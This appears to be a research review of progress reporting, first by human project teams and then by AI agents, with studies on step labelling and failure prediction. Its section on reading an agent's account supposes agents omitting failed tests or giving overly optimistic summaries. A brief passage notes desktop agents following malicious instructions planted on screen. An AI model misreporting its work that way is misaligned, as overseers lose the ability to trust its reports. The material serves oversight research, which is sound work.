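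NASA's DE-A project, which produced control software for a satellite, had estimation errors of about this size. The team expected to write 16,000 instructions and wrote 24,400, or 53% more. It planned for 1,100 person-days of work and needed 2,200. If it had measured progress as the share of planned effort spent, it would have reported "90% complete" after 990 person-days, with 55% of the effort still to come. The schedule slipped much less, from 320 working days to 380, because the satellite's launch depended on the software and NASA kept adding people. Judged only by the finishing date, the original estimate would have seemed fairly good.

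Much of the work late in a project is redoing things the team had already counted as finished. *The rework cycle*, an article on project management, identifies this rework as what earned value leaves out. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) gives the reported progress of two chip-design projects, which it calls Python and Rattlesnake. The fourth column below shows when each project would have finished if its average pace up to the original deadline had continued.

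| Project | Planned finish | Reported progress at that date | Finish at the same pace | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Week 39 | 73% | Week 53 | Week 69 |
| Rattlesnake | Week 34 | 79% | Week 43 | Week 81 |

Rattlesnake looked healthier than Python at its deadline and finished later. Its schedule allowed no time for rework, but tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, and tests of the second revealed more. The two projects show that a manager can already know a project is late, correct for its slow pace, and still be wrong by months. Ford and Sterman chose both to illustrate the syndrome, so they aren't evidence of how often such extrapolations fail.

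### Honest mistakes and concealed problems

Everyone in the worked example was honest, but real teams may also slant their reports. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) distinguishes reports that make a project look better than it is from reports that make it look worse. For instance, a manager might exaggerate difficulties to win more time or staff. The cases that Ford and Sterman collected from engineering companies all involve hiding bad news.

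At one large defence contractor, staff called the weekly meeting of team leaders "the liars' club". Each leader knew that their own part was late and hoped somebody else would admit a delay first. The deadline stood and nobody took the blame as long as everyone kept quiet. If one leader confessed, the schedule would slip, and the others could use the extra time to fix their own problems unnoticed. Smaller motives also delayed reports. Design engineers at an electronics company put off reporting faults because each report meant time-consuming paperwork. A manager at a car maker described an unwritten rule that engineers should not mention a problem until they had solved it.

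Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project with and without people hiding problems, which gives a rough idea of how much of the delay came from concealment. When nobody concealed anything, the simulated project finished around week 62, already 23 weeks late. When people in three of its four phases concealed every fault they found, it finished in week 77. Total work rose from 134% to 200% of the planned scope, because people built on faulty work that they later had to replace. At one point reported progress fell for ten weeks while tests exposed faults hidden in the earlier phases.

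Honest misjudgement accounts for 23 weeks of the simulated delay, and complete concealment adds only 15 more. The model's settings include a guess that the real team hid half of the problems it found. Still, the real project finished in week 69, between the finish dates in the two simulations, and only a very different model would make concealment the main cause.

Some reports repeat an estimate that the team once believed, though it may now believe something quite different. DE-A's managers kept the original schedule through most of the design and coding, although they could see the project growing. Abdel-Hamid quotes the software consultant DeMarco's explanation that a manager who revises an estimate now may have to revise it again later and look bad twice.

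### Optimism without a boss to please

People also underestimate their own remaining work when they have little reason to impress anyone. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of this error, in which people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

The first study is the most relevant to unfinished work, because it questioned 37 psychology students whose final-year theses were nearly complete. On average they expected to submit in 34 days and took 55. Only 30% met their own best estimate. The interviewer also asked when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half managed even that date. (The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real error was larger.)

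Still, the correlation between the students' predicted and actual times was 0.77, so those who expected to need longer usually did. A supervisor could have used these estimates to identify the students most likely to be late, but not to decide when to book the examiners.

Buehler and colleagues found good evidence that the optimism was sincere. In their second study, students predicted when they would finish tasks they planned to complete within a week. Those who knew the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% sure of meeting their predictions for academic work, and 37% of them did. In the third study, students thought aloud while predicting. Plans for the task made up 71% of their thoughts, possible future problems 3%, and past problems 1%.

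The last two studies tested ways to correct the error. In the first, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. One group predicted when they would finish without any prompting. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish this exercise if they followed their usual habits, and described how events could lead to that date. In the second study, outside observers predicted when the unprompted students would finish. The observers knew each student's deadline and prediction, and read the student's plans, past record or both.

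| Who predicted | Average prediction (days) | Average actual time (days) | Typical error (days) | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, unprompted | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who applied past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Outside observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Students' predictions barely changed when they only remembered past experience. Applying that experience to the prediction removed the bias, but the typical error stayed the same size because some students were now too pessimistic. Observers tended to be too pessimistic and were no more accurate than the students. Part of the problem was that students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise several days early. A base rate drawn from faulty memories, or from tasks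 unlike the present one, can mislead a careful forecaster.

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that, in earlier experiments, paying people for accurate predictions made them less optimistic, while paying them for speed made them more optimistic. A company that gives a team a bonus for finishing early should therefore be wary of that team's forecasts.

### Bets on colleagues' deadlines

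A company can also ask staff who don't have to sign the status report. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets in which employees of Google, Ford and Firm X, an anonymous basic-materials company, bet on business questions. Google's employees bet play money, which they could exchange for raffle tickets. One question was whether a chat feature would launch in Gmail by the end of the quarter.

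In a draft of the same paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) compare the markets' mean squared errors with those of the companies' own experts:

| Company | What the market forecast | Who made the rival forecast | Market's error as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly vehicle sales | Official sales forecaster | 74% |
| Google | Demand for its products | Employee who set the market's ranges | 73% |
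| Firm X | Economic figures | Employee who set the market's ranges or threshold | 91–92% |

The pooled judgement of staff was more accurate every time. Ford's result could be luck, since it rests on 78 forecasts. The experts at Google and Firm X may not have tried very hard, since they were only dividing the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges so that betting could start.

None of these comparisons involved a deadline, and deadlines are where Google's staff were most biased. In 38 markets on project completion, bettors greatly overrated the chance of finishing on time. The fitted results imply that when the price gave a project a 50% chance, the true chance was about 25%, with a margin of error of 13 points either way. Markets on demand and product quality showed no clear optimism. (Ford's staff were also too optimistic about which new car features would appeal to focus groups, though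 the published paper singles out Google's optimism as the most notable bias.)

Some of this optimism may have been meant to impress management, because people working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success. But they made only a tenth of the trades. Prices also shifted 3 to 4 points toward optimism after a 2% rise in Google's share price, which looks more like a change in traders' mood than tactics.

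These prices are also repeated re-estimates, since employees could keep betting until the question was settled. Bets on good outcomes were fairly priced in the first two trades of a market, about 10 points too expensive by trades 26 to 50, and 16 points too expensive by trades 101 to 200. These figures cover all of Google's business questions, and the later ones come only from the busier markets, which may have attracted more enthusiasm. Even so, there is no sign here that optimism faded as the answer approached. The thesis students were already near the end when they made their poor predictions, and DE-A's managers did not change their schedule for most of the project. Abdel-Hamid expects estimates to improve once testing makes the remaining work visible, which may happen very late.

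People did improve from one market to the next. The optimism at Google had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Experienced bettors were better at avoiding overpriced bets, and those who had lost money tended to stop playing. The experienced bettors had the advantage of having seen many questions settled, which a team in the middle of one long project lacks.

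Senior managers do not always welcome accurate forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior managers asked for prediction markets to be closed or limited after the markets forecast trouble with a project. But at Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that staff betting on a hiring goal had correctly expected management to keep missing it, and joked about their "lack of brown-nosing". Management met the goal the next quarter.

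### Reading an agent's account of its own work

An overseer reading an AI agent's summary is in much the same position as a manager reading a status report, because whoever did the work also wrote the account of it. Suppose an agent lists ten subtasks, completes eight and reports 80% progress. The 80% covers only the subtasks on the list, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may have left out the hardest part. If it runs the full tests only at the end, the missing work won't show up until then, as happened in the worked example.

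Unlike most managers, though, the overseer can usually read the whole trajectory. If the agent leaves a failed test out of its summary, the failure is still in the record, and the overseer can open the files or rerun the test. This makes concealment much easier to catch if someone checks. An agent also lacks some human motives for hiding problems, such as protecting colleagues or a promotion, but training on the approval of people who can't check the work could still favour overly optimistic summaries.

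The full record helps much less with honest underestimates of the work, because it can't list work that nobody has discovered yet. In the Python simulation, complete openness would have prevented at most 15 of the 38 weeks of delay. The proportion for agents may be very different, but an accurate summary of an incomplete plan will still be too optimistic.

An overseer is like Buehler's observers, who were more cautious than the students doing the work but no more accurate. The observers had to rely on what the students remembered about earlier assignments. A company that keeps its agents' trajectories can look up how often the same agent finished similar tasks and how long it took, which is a much better base rate if the tasks really are similar.

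An overseer can also use the trajectory to track how the agent's list of subtasks grows. In the worked example, the known remaining work stayed at 10 units for five weeks because the team was discovering new work as fast as it completed known work. Reported progress still rose from 90% to 93% over that time, which looks like slow but real progress. An overseer who counts the remaining subtasks at regular intervals would notice the problem sooner than one who reads percentages. Asking the agent to test the parts together early would reveal extra work sooner, at least when that work comes from faults the tests can detect.

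## People labelling the steps of AI agents

A count of finished subtasks means more if somebody other than the agent wrote the list. Annotators work from such a list in OSWorld-Pro, a benchmark of desktop tasks that Wang and colleagues built at Nvidia. An AI model first split each of the 305 tasks into subgoals, 2,814 in total, and people corrected the lists. The annotators then labelled every step in a recorded run of each task.

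Annotators answer four questions about a step, in a fixed order. In the guidelines' example, an agent must open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change the slide's title and save the file under a new name. When the agent clicks the "New Slide" button, the annotator marks that the step targets the second subgoal, that this subgoal is feasible and that the step made progress on it. If the click produced the slide, the annotator also marks the subgoal as completed.

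The kappas in the table measure agreement between the annotators and reviewers who labelled the same runs separately. The last two columns give macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for how closely a reviewer and an AI model matched the human labels used as the standard. A judge who always answered "yes" would score roughly 40 for progress.

| Question about the step | Kappa | Reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
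| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress on it? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete it? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best AI judge overall. It nearly matched people at naming the subgoal and noticing when it was complete, but did far worse on feasibility and progress, the two questions on which people also agreed least. Wang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective. In their examples, a feasible subgoal can look infeasible because the menu option it needs is in a submenu the agent hasn't opened, and progress is hard to judge when a step adds both a function and a bug.

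The AI judge, Sol, called subgoals infeasible less often when it used more reasoning. It did so for 9.7% of steps without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning, while people did so for 15.3%. Sol may have been too optimistic, but because the human labels are the standard here, we can't tell from the gap whether Sol or the people were closer to the truth.

### Clear tasks, read from start to finish

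Wang and colleagues kept only tasks on which annotators should agree fairly easily. Annotators skipped any task whose goal scored below 5 out of 5 for clarity or whose subgoals didn't build on one another. Each task's list of subgoals set out in advance what could count as progress. A request like "make this program faster" comes with no such list, so an overseer would have to decide on the subgoals before judging progress.

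A step towards an infeasible subgoal can't count as progress. This rule settles about 15% of the progress labels but explains little of the agreement. If annotators and reviewers used each label equally often, their kappa for progress would still be at least 0.81 on the steps that both considered feasible. Corrections could matter more, because reviewers sent a task back when they disagreed on more than 5% of its steps. The kappas would be too high if they include labels that annotators corrected afterwards, though Wang and colleagues present them as agreement between independent annotators.

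The annotators could look at later steps when labelling a step. Their guidelines don't forbid this, and some of the rules require it. Under one rule, a subgoal is complete only in the agent's final attempt, so an annotator has to know whether another attempt follows. Under another, a step that checks earlier work can count as progress if it reveals something that changes the next action, so the annotator has to see that action. Feasibility is also much easier to judge for someone who has watched the agent find a hidden menu option ten steps later. The kappas therefore measure agreement among people who could see what happened next, and people who saw only the run so far might agree less.

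Agents can make progress on a subgoal without ever completing it. This happened with 8.4% of subgoals. Agents spent an average of 18.7 steps on each, and together these steps made up about a quarter of the dataset's total. Many of them may still deserve a progress label under the rules.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the dataset's 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 person-hours to produce. Each of the roughly 16,800 steps has four labels, so the work took about 18 minutes per step. The runs averaged only 55 steps, and at the same rate a run of 1,000 steps would take 300 hours to label. GPT-5.6 Sol judged all 305 tasks for about $250, which explains why developers would like to use AI judges even though they are weak at judging progress.

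### Helpful, neutral or harmful

The practice of labelling individual steps came to AI agents from mathematics. According to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first dataset to label the steps of mathematical solutions was PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. PRM800K covers about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

A reader can check a line of mathematics against the lines above it. If a solution goes from 3x + 6 = 12 to 3x = 6 and then to x = 3, the second line is right and the third is wrong, whatever comes next. Even in mathematics, these labels don't give the chance of reaching the answer, because a correct line may not help solve the problem. When an agent opens a file, there is no claim to check, and whether opening it helped depends on what the file contains and what the agent does with it. Some of an agent's mistakes, such as deleting a file or emailing the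 wrong person, are also harder to undo than a wrong line of algebra.

Fan and colleagues therefore use three labels. A step is helpful if it is correct and clearly advances the task, and harmful if it is wrong or counterproductive. It is neutral if it is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as visiting a valid web address that returns an error. The researchers point out that it often becomes clear only later whether a neutral step was useful, for example when the agent uses evidence from that step. Even the best AI judges they tested had more trouble with neutral steps than with the other two.

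The 8,509 labelled steps come from 1,000 runs, in which five models each attempted the same 200 tasks. Two experts labelled every run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, for a kappa of 0.767.

Early trials showed that people struggled to agree on the more complex tasks, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and labels from three AI models. To check whether the AI labels had biased the annotators, they had a separate group relabel 100 runs without those labels. The new labels matched the old ones on 84.1% of steps, which Fan and colleagues took as a sign that the AI labels mostly made the job easier. But disagreement rose from 10.9% to 15.9% of steps, and if the mix of labels stayed the same, kappa fell to about 0.66. The experiment changed both the annotators and the help they received, so it can't show which caused the drop.

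The number of labels overstates the amount of evidence because the labels are not fully independent. Under one labelling rule, every step that depends on an earlier harmful step also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Two annotators who agree on the first error can therefore agree on the next ten steps without making ten separate judgements.

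The labels do differ between runs that succeeded and runs that failed:

| Type of task | Helpful steps in successful runs | Helpful steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions needing web searches (GAIA) | 81% | 27% |
| Conversations with customers (τ²-Bench) | 89% | 47% |
| Calls to software tools (BFCL) | 92% | 64% |

The table shows that a sample of steps can be misleading. Someone who looked at one random step of a failed tool-calling run would usually find it helpful. The share of helpful steps can also make a weak agent look better than it is. The smallest model in the dataset had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of helpful steps, because it tended to give up on hard tasks before it could make many mistakes. The table doesn't show that annotators could have predicted how a run would end, because people who have read the whole run and the official solution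 can usually tell how it ended.

### Three people and one coding run

People have agreed far less about when to interrupt an agent. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three annotators the same written rubric and a single run of 56 actions, in which a Claude model eventually fixed a bug in astropy, a code library for astronomers. The annotators marked any action at which they thought the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it didn't understand. Under the rubric, interventions were supposed to be the exception.

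The annotators, whom Modgil calls A, B and C, flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action had a flag from all three.

| Pair | Actions both flagged | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 86% | 0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | 63% | −0.18 |

Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for three people at once, was 0.05, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Pairs of people often gave the same answer, but mostly because neither had flagged the action.

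These figures are very uncertain because they come from 29 flags in one run. If B and C had placed their flags at random, they would have had no action in common about 14% of the time, so their negative kappa doesn't show that they systematically disagreed. A and B would have shared three or more actions by chance only about 3% of the time, so they probably did notice some of the same problems.

The scoring also lowers agreement between people who differ only in how readily they intervene. Even if C had flagged all six of the actions B flagged, their kappa would have been only 0.49, because C flagged nine others. If one annotator flags action 42 and another flags action 44, the scoring counts two disagreements, though they may have the same problem in mind. Modgil reports that the annotators and the automatic detectors in the study broadly agreed on a troubled stretch between about actions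 29 and 50.

Still, the instructions were clearly hard to follow. One annotator's first attempt flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, and Modgil discarded it and explained the task again. The result also doesn't show who was right. The agent succeeded without help, so perhaps nobody needed to intervene.

Two other studies found much better agreement on questions that sound similar. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, had three people judge whether each of 2,264 actions by desktop agents served the user's task. Inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful actions still passed if they were genuine attempts to help. Before the labelling, an experienced annotator had removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space. More than half of the actions that failed followed malicious instructions planted on the screen. Such actions are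 presumably easier to recognise than a poor search strategy.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) had two people decide whether an overseer should intervene in each of 60 short agent episodes. Their kappa was 0.967, which means they disagreed on only one episode if about half of the episodes called for intervention. Modgil's annotators had a similar task, but they had to choose when the overseer should intervene, whereas these two seem to have given one verdict per episode.

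| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Interventions as Labels* | Does this episode need an intervention? | 0.967 |
| Wang and colleagues | Did this step advance a listed subgoal? | 0.869 |
| Ning and colleagues | Does this action serve the user's task? | 0.84 |
| Fan and colleagues | Was this step helpful, neutral or harmful? | 0.767 |
| Modgil | Should someone interrupt here? | 0.05 |

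These measures correct for chance in slightly different ways, but that can't account for a gap this large.

Much of the difference in agreement probably comes from the questions the annotators were asked. They can see on the screen whether a click created a slide, but the decision to interrupt depends on how likely the agent is to recover by itself, whether advice would help and how disruptive an interruption would be. Two people can agree about everything the agent has done and still weigh these factors differently. The rubrics also differ in how much they leave to the annotators' judgment. OSWorld-Pro has rules for redundant checks, tidying up and blocked subgoals, while Modgil's annotators had to decide for themselves how badly a task must be going to justify interrupting. Nvidia's annotators also had at least six months of experience with this kind of work and had to pass tests on sample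 tasks.

An overseer's decision during a run looks more like Modgil's question than the others, because the overseer has no list of correct subgoals and the choice of moment matters. One coding run isn't enough to establish how much people disagree about that choice, but the high kappas from the other studies don't apply to it.

### Labels checked against repeated runs

Yao and colleagues thought it impractical to check labels on long tasks by rerunning the agent, but Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for shorter tasks in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Their agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified in at most 100 steps. They studied 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts, so that failure was never certain from the start.

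For each run, they rebuilt the workspace as it stood at many steps and let the agent continue from each one, typically 8 to 32 times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates V, the probability that the agent succeeds from that state. A single run took about 331 continuations, including those that tested labels.

One person with a software-engineering background then read 40 runs, 30 failed and 10 successful, without knowing which were which. The task was to mark the first mistake in each run, if there was one. This annotator found a mistake in 23 of the failed runs. Here is where those marks fell:

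| Position of the marked step | Marks |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop in V | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 2 |
| After the largest drop, but before the point of no return | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 10 |

The point of no return is the step from which Shen and colleagues could be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%. Ten of the 23 marks came too late for this agent to rescue the run alone, although a hint or a stronger agent taking over might still have saved it. Shen and colleagues also had repeated runs from just before and just after ten of the marked steps. The chance of success fell at five of those ten steps.

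The marks were late because the damage usually happened early and looked harmless. The largest drop in the agent's chance of success typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. At that point the agent was usually just reading. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of matplotlib, a plotting library. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before that search, and in none started after it. A reader sees an ordinary search, and the first visible error appears later, when the agent acts on the wrong idea. AI judges had the same difficulty. Only seven of the 162 marks made by four models fell at the largest drop.

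Part of the problem is that people asked for "the first mistake" have to choose a single step, even when the chance of success fell gradually. In 30 of the 47 runs, it fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues' own method identified the exact step of the largest drop in only 28% of simulated trials.

A real mistake can also leave V almost unchanged, because the value before a step already accounts for what the agent usually does next. Suppose an agent misreads a certain file nine times out of ten. Its chance of success is then low before it opens the file, and the misreading lowers it only slightly. An annotator who marks the misreading has found an error, but that error hardly affects Shen and colleagues' measure, which identifies only where a run went worse than the agent usually does from the same point.

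The human part of the study is also small. It used one annotator, and estimated the drop in success at a marked step from as few as 16 continuations on each side of the step. With 16 on each side and a success chance near 30%, the standard error of the estimated drop is 16 percentage points, so some of the five steps that showed no drop may have had a modest one. The finding that the annotator marked steps late is better supported, since it doesn't depend on those ten comparisons. The annotator could also read each run to the end, which someone overseeing an unfinished task can't do.

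### Forecasts from part of a run

A search of research preprints found no study in which people read part of an agent's run, forecast whether it would succeed, and had their forecasts scored against the outcome. The closest evidence comes from labels that Shen and colleagues collected for another purpose. If finding a mistake counts as a forecast of failure, their annotator was right about 23 of the 30 failed runs and 9 of the 10 successful ones. That is 80% correct, compared with 75% for calling every run a failure. The AUROC is about 0.83, so the annotator could tell good runs from bad ones fairly well. But the annotator judged finished runs, with only the test results hidden, so the result reflects skill at code review more than skill at forecasting. Ten successful runs are also too few to give a precise figure.

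In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), participants watched three complete runs of a simple scripted agent moving around a grid, then saw the start of another and predicted the agent's next five moves. Someone could predict every move correctly without knowing whether the agent would reach its goal.

The missing experiment would need little new data. Fan and colleagues have 1,000 runs with known outcomes, and researchers could cut them off at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their length and ask people how likely each run is to succeed. Shen and colleagues' released curves would allow a sharper test. They estimate V at many points in each run, so a forecast of 40% could be compared with how often the agent succeeded from that state, instead of with one success or failure. The first third of those runs would be especially informative, because it usually contains the most damaging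 step, and a reader would have to notice that step among ordinary file searches.

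## How much an unfinished agent run reveals about its outcome

No one has tested people's forecasts from partial runs, but several research groups have trained software to predict an agent's success from part of its run. Their results set a minimum on how much information a partial run contains about its outcome. If a program can separate failing runs from successful ones at step 20, the first 20 steps must contain evidence of the outcome, and a person might learn to find it. A program may fail to separate them either because the evidence isn't there yet or because the program misses it.

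Some of these programs look very good. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make benchmarks cheaper. Running a leading model once through the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified costs $715 to $935, and developers repeat the benchmark whenever they change an agent. After every step of a run, one classifier estimates the chance of success and another estimates the chance of failure. Both are trained on past runs with known outcomes. Once either estimate reaches 95%, the system stops the run and records the predicted outcome as the agent's score.

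In one run that Shi and colleagues describe, an agent took 45 steps to fix the way a library writes file paths. It made its only change to the library's code at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing. An observer who knew the correct fix could have stopped the run after that change.

Sixteen models produced the 7,805 runs in the SWE-bench test. EarlyEval stopped 34.8% of them, predicted the outcome correctly in 95.0% of those, and saved 26% of all steps. Neither classifier reached the confidence threshold on the other 65%, which probably include the runs where an overseer would most want help. With the threshold lowered to 75%, EarlyEval stopped about 79% of runs and saved 63% of steps, but about 12% of its predictions were wrong.

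EarlyEval's classifiers also receive information from the reference solution, the fix that a human programmer wrote. Of the 517 numbers each classifier receives at every step, 54 measure how far the files, functions and tests the agent has touched overlap with that fix. Another 28 describe the task and its solution, such as the size of the fix and the difficulty rating of the bug. The overseer of a real task has none of these 82 numbers, but they matter little. Without them, EarlyEval still stopped 32.1% of runs with 93.9% accuracy. It stopped only 23.4% when Shi and colleagues removed the 115 numbers that describe the agent's behaviour, such as counts of edits, errors and repeated commands.

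EarlyEval trained its classifiers on attempts by 15 models and tested them on attempts by a sixteenth, but all 16 models had attempted the same tasks. If nearly all of the other models failed a task, a classifier that recognises the task can predict failure without using any information about the current attempt. We therefore can't tell from the 95% result whether EarlyEval can detect an attempt that is going wrong or only a task that is hard.

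### Hard tasks and bad attempts

The right response to a failure depends on its cause. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, recommend stopping or asking a person for help if the task is too hard, and switching to a stronger model if the current one is weak. A retry makes sense only if the same model often succeeds at the task and this attempt happened to go badly.

EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show with two real tasks how easily a score can hide the difference. One agent attempted two bugs in Django, a web framework, ten times each. It fixed the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Now take a predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. AUROC compares each of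 the ten failures with each of the ten successes:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit for correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The overall AUROC is 0.90, which sounds excellent. Within either task it is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score.

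In this example, 18 of the 100 pairs compare attempts at the same task. That share shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows, and it was about 0.07% in a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each. Getting all of those same-task pairs right instead of all wrong would change a predictor's overall AUROC by less than 0.001.

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues therefore calculated a within-task AUROC, which compares successful attempts only with failed attempts by the same model at the same task. They began with 80,036 runs in which three Llama 3 models used SWE-agent, a framework that lets a language model edit and test code. Their predictor used simple features of the run so far, such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the vocabulary of the text. They tested it only on tasks that were not in its training data.

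| What the predictor uses | Runs still going | Overall AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the model's failure rate on the task | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

After two turns, the predictor was barely better than chance at telling a bad attempt from a good one. After 20 turns, it still got about a third of the comparisons wrong. Part of the improvement might come from easier comparisons among the remaining runs, since more than half had ended by then. But among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so evidence did accumulate up to that point.

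The same approach did no better than chance within tasks on 67,074 runs of a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in another framework, OpenHands. From two turns to twenty, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501, while the overall AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. Limiting the SWE-agent predictor to the eight features available for OpenHands changed its within-task results by at most 0.035, so the choice of features doesn't explain the contrast.

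They also trained EarlyEval's classifiers on the OpenHands runs and tested them on new tasks. The overall AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but the within-task AUROC five steps into the run was between 0.45 and 0.52, which is about chance. EarlyEval can still serve its intended purpose, since a developer who wants a cheap benchmark score doesn't care why a prediction is right, but the reason matters to an overseer deciding whether to interrupt one attempt.

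Stronger agents may fail in less obvious ways. Across 17 models working as general assistants, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because there were only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or 60 per model. But the SWE-agent runs show the same tendency with far more data. After ten turns, the within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. Perhaps weak agents often fail by repeating a broken command, while strong ones fail after making a wrong choice that looks reasonable. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues don't claim that strength is the cause, since the models also differ in other ways.

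Results for newer models are similar. Shi and Assunção examined seven, including Claude Opus 4.6, on SWE-bench Verified. A difficulty score based on how many of 16 other models failed each task had an overall AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that used the run had about 0.62. Adding the run to information about the task and the model did not measurably improve predictions. However, each model attempted each task only once, so comparisons within a task were always between different models. The predictors scored about 0.61 on those comparisons, mostly by distinguishing the stronger model from the weaker one. When the weaker model succeeded, they scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

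### Whether an expert would see more

Most of these predictors count words and actions. An experienced programmer reading the same run might notice that the agent has misunderstood the bug or opened the wrong module, which a count of error messages would not reveal.

There is good evidence that simple predictors miss a lot of the information in a run. By the end of a coding run, the record contains the finished code, which almost entirely determines the outcome. Yet on complete OpenHands runs, EarlyEval's classifiers had a within-task AUROC below 0.58. In Shen and colleagues' study, the programmer who searched finished runs for mistakes had an AUROC of about 0.83, although that figure also includes comparisons between different tasks. If the classifiers miss so much in a finished run, their failure on the first five steps can't prove that those steps hold no information.

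Shen and colleagues' reruns show directly that early steps can contain some information about a run's outcome. The file search that ruined the matplotlib run was in the record by step 6, though a reader might not have recognised its importance.

More capable predictors have not found much, though. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, trained a small language model to read the text of OpenHands runs up to the 20,000-token mark (a token is a word or part of one). By then, 88% of the agents had run tests and a third had edited code. The model's within-task AUROC was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.51). Predictors trained only on differences between successful and failed attempts at the same task did no better. The language model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so its programming ability was far below an expert's.

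EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict success from the internal activations of two agents after one to ten turns. Such probes might detect signs of failure that don't appear in the text. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one agent and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The probes could identify almost perfectly which project the agent was working on, so the method could extract information from the activations. For one of the agents, the data ruled out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55. But the probes were linear, so they would have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

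Large language models asked for a forecast do poorly too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models from the GPT and Claude families usually became less confident as a run went on, whether it ended in success or failure. Their average estimates for successful and failing runs never differed by more than five percentage points. Finished work could also mislead them. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% before the agent started to 82% after the model saw a plausible but incorrect fix. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that agents state at their final step, but that score compares runs of different tasks, and confidence stated at the final step comes too late to redirect the run.

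Even finished runs are hard to judge when the attempts are closely matched. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a model on real coding sessions to score complete runs. On tasks with both successes and failures, the model's pick from eight attempts was correct 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. But the eight attempts came from two Claude models. With four attempts from a single model, the improvement over chance was only 3.9 points for one model and 2.6 for the other.

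There is also a limit that no reader can beat, because the outcome of an unfinished run isn't settled yet. Suppose that by step 10 half of an agent's attempts at a task have a success probability of p, and the other half have 1 − p, with p above one half. An ideal reader knows which half each attempt belongs to. A share p of the failures comes from the worse half, and a share p of the successes comes from the better half. The reader ranks p² of the pairs correctly and ties on 2p(1 − p), which count half, so

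AUROC = p² + p(1 − p) = p

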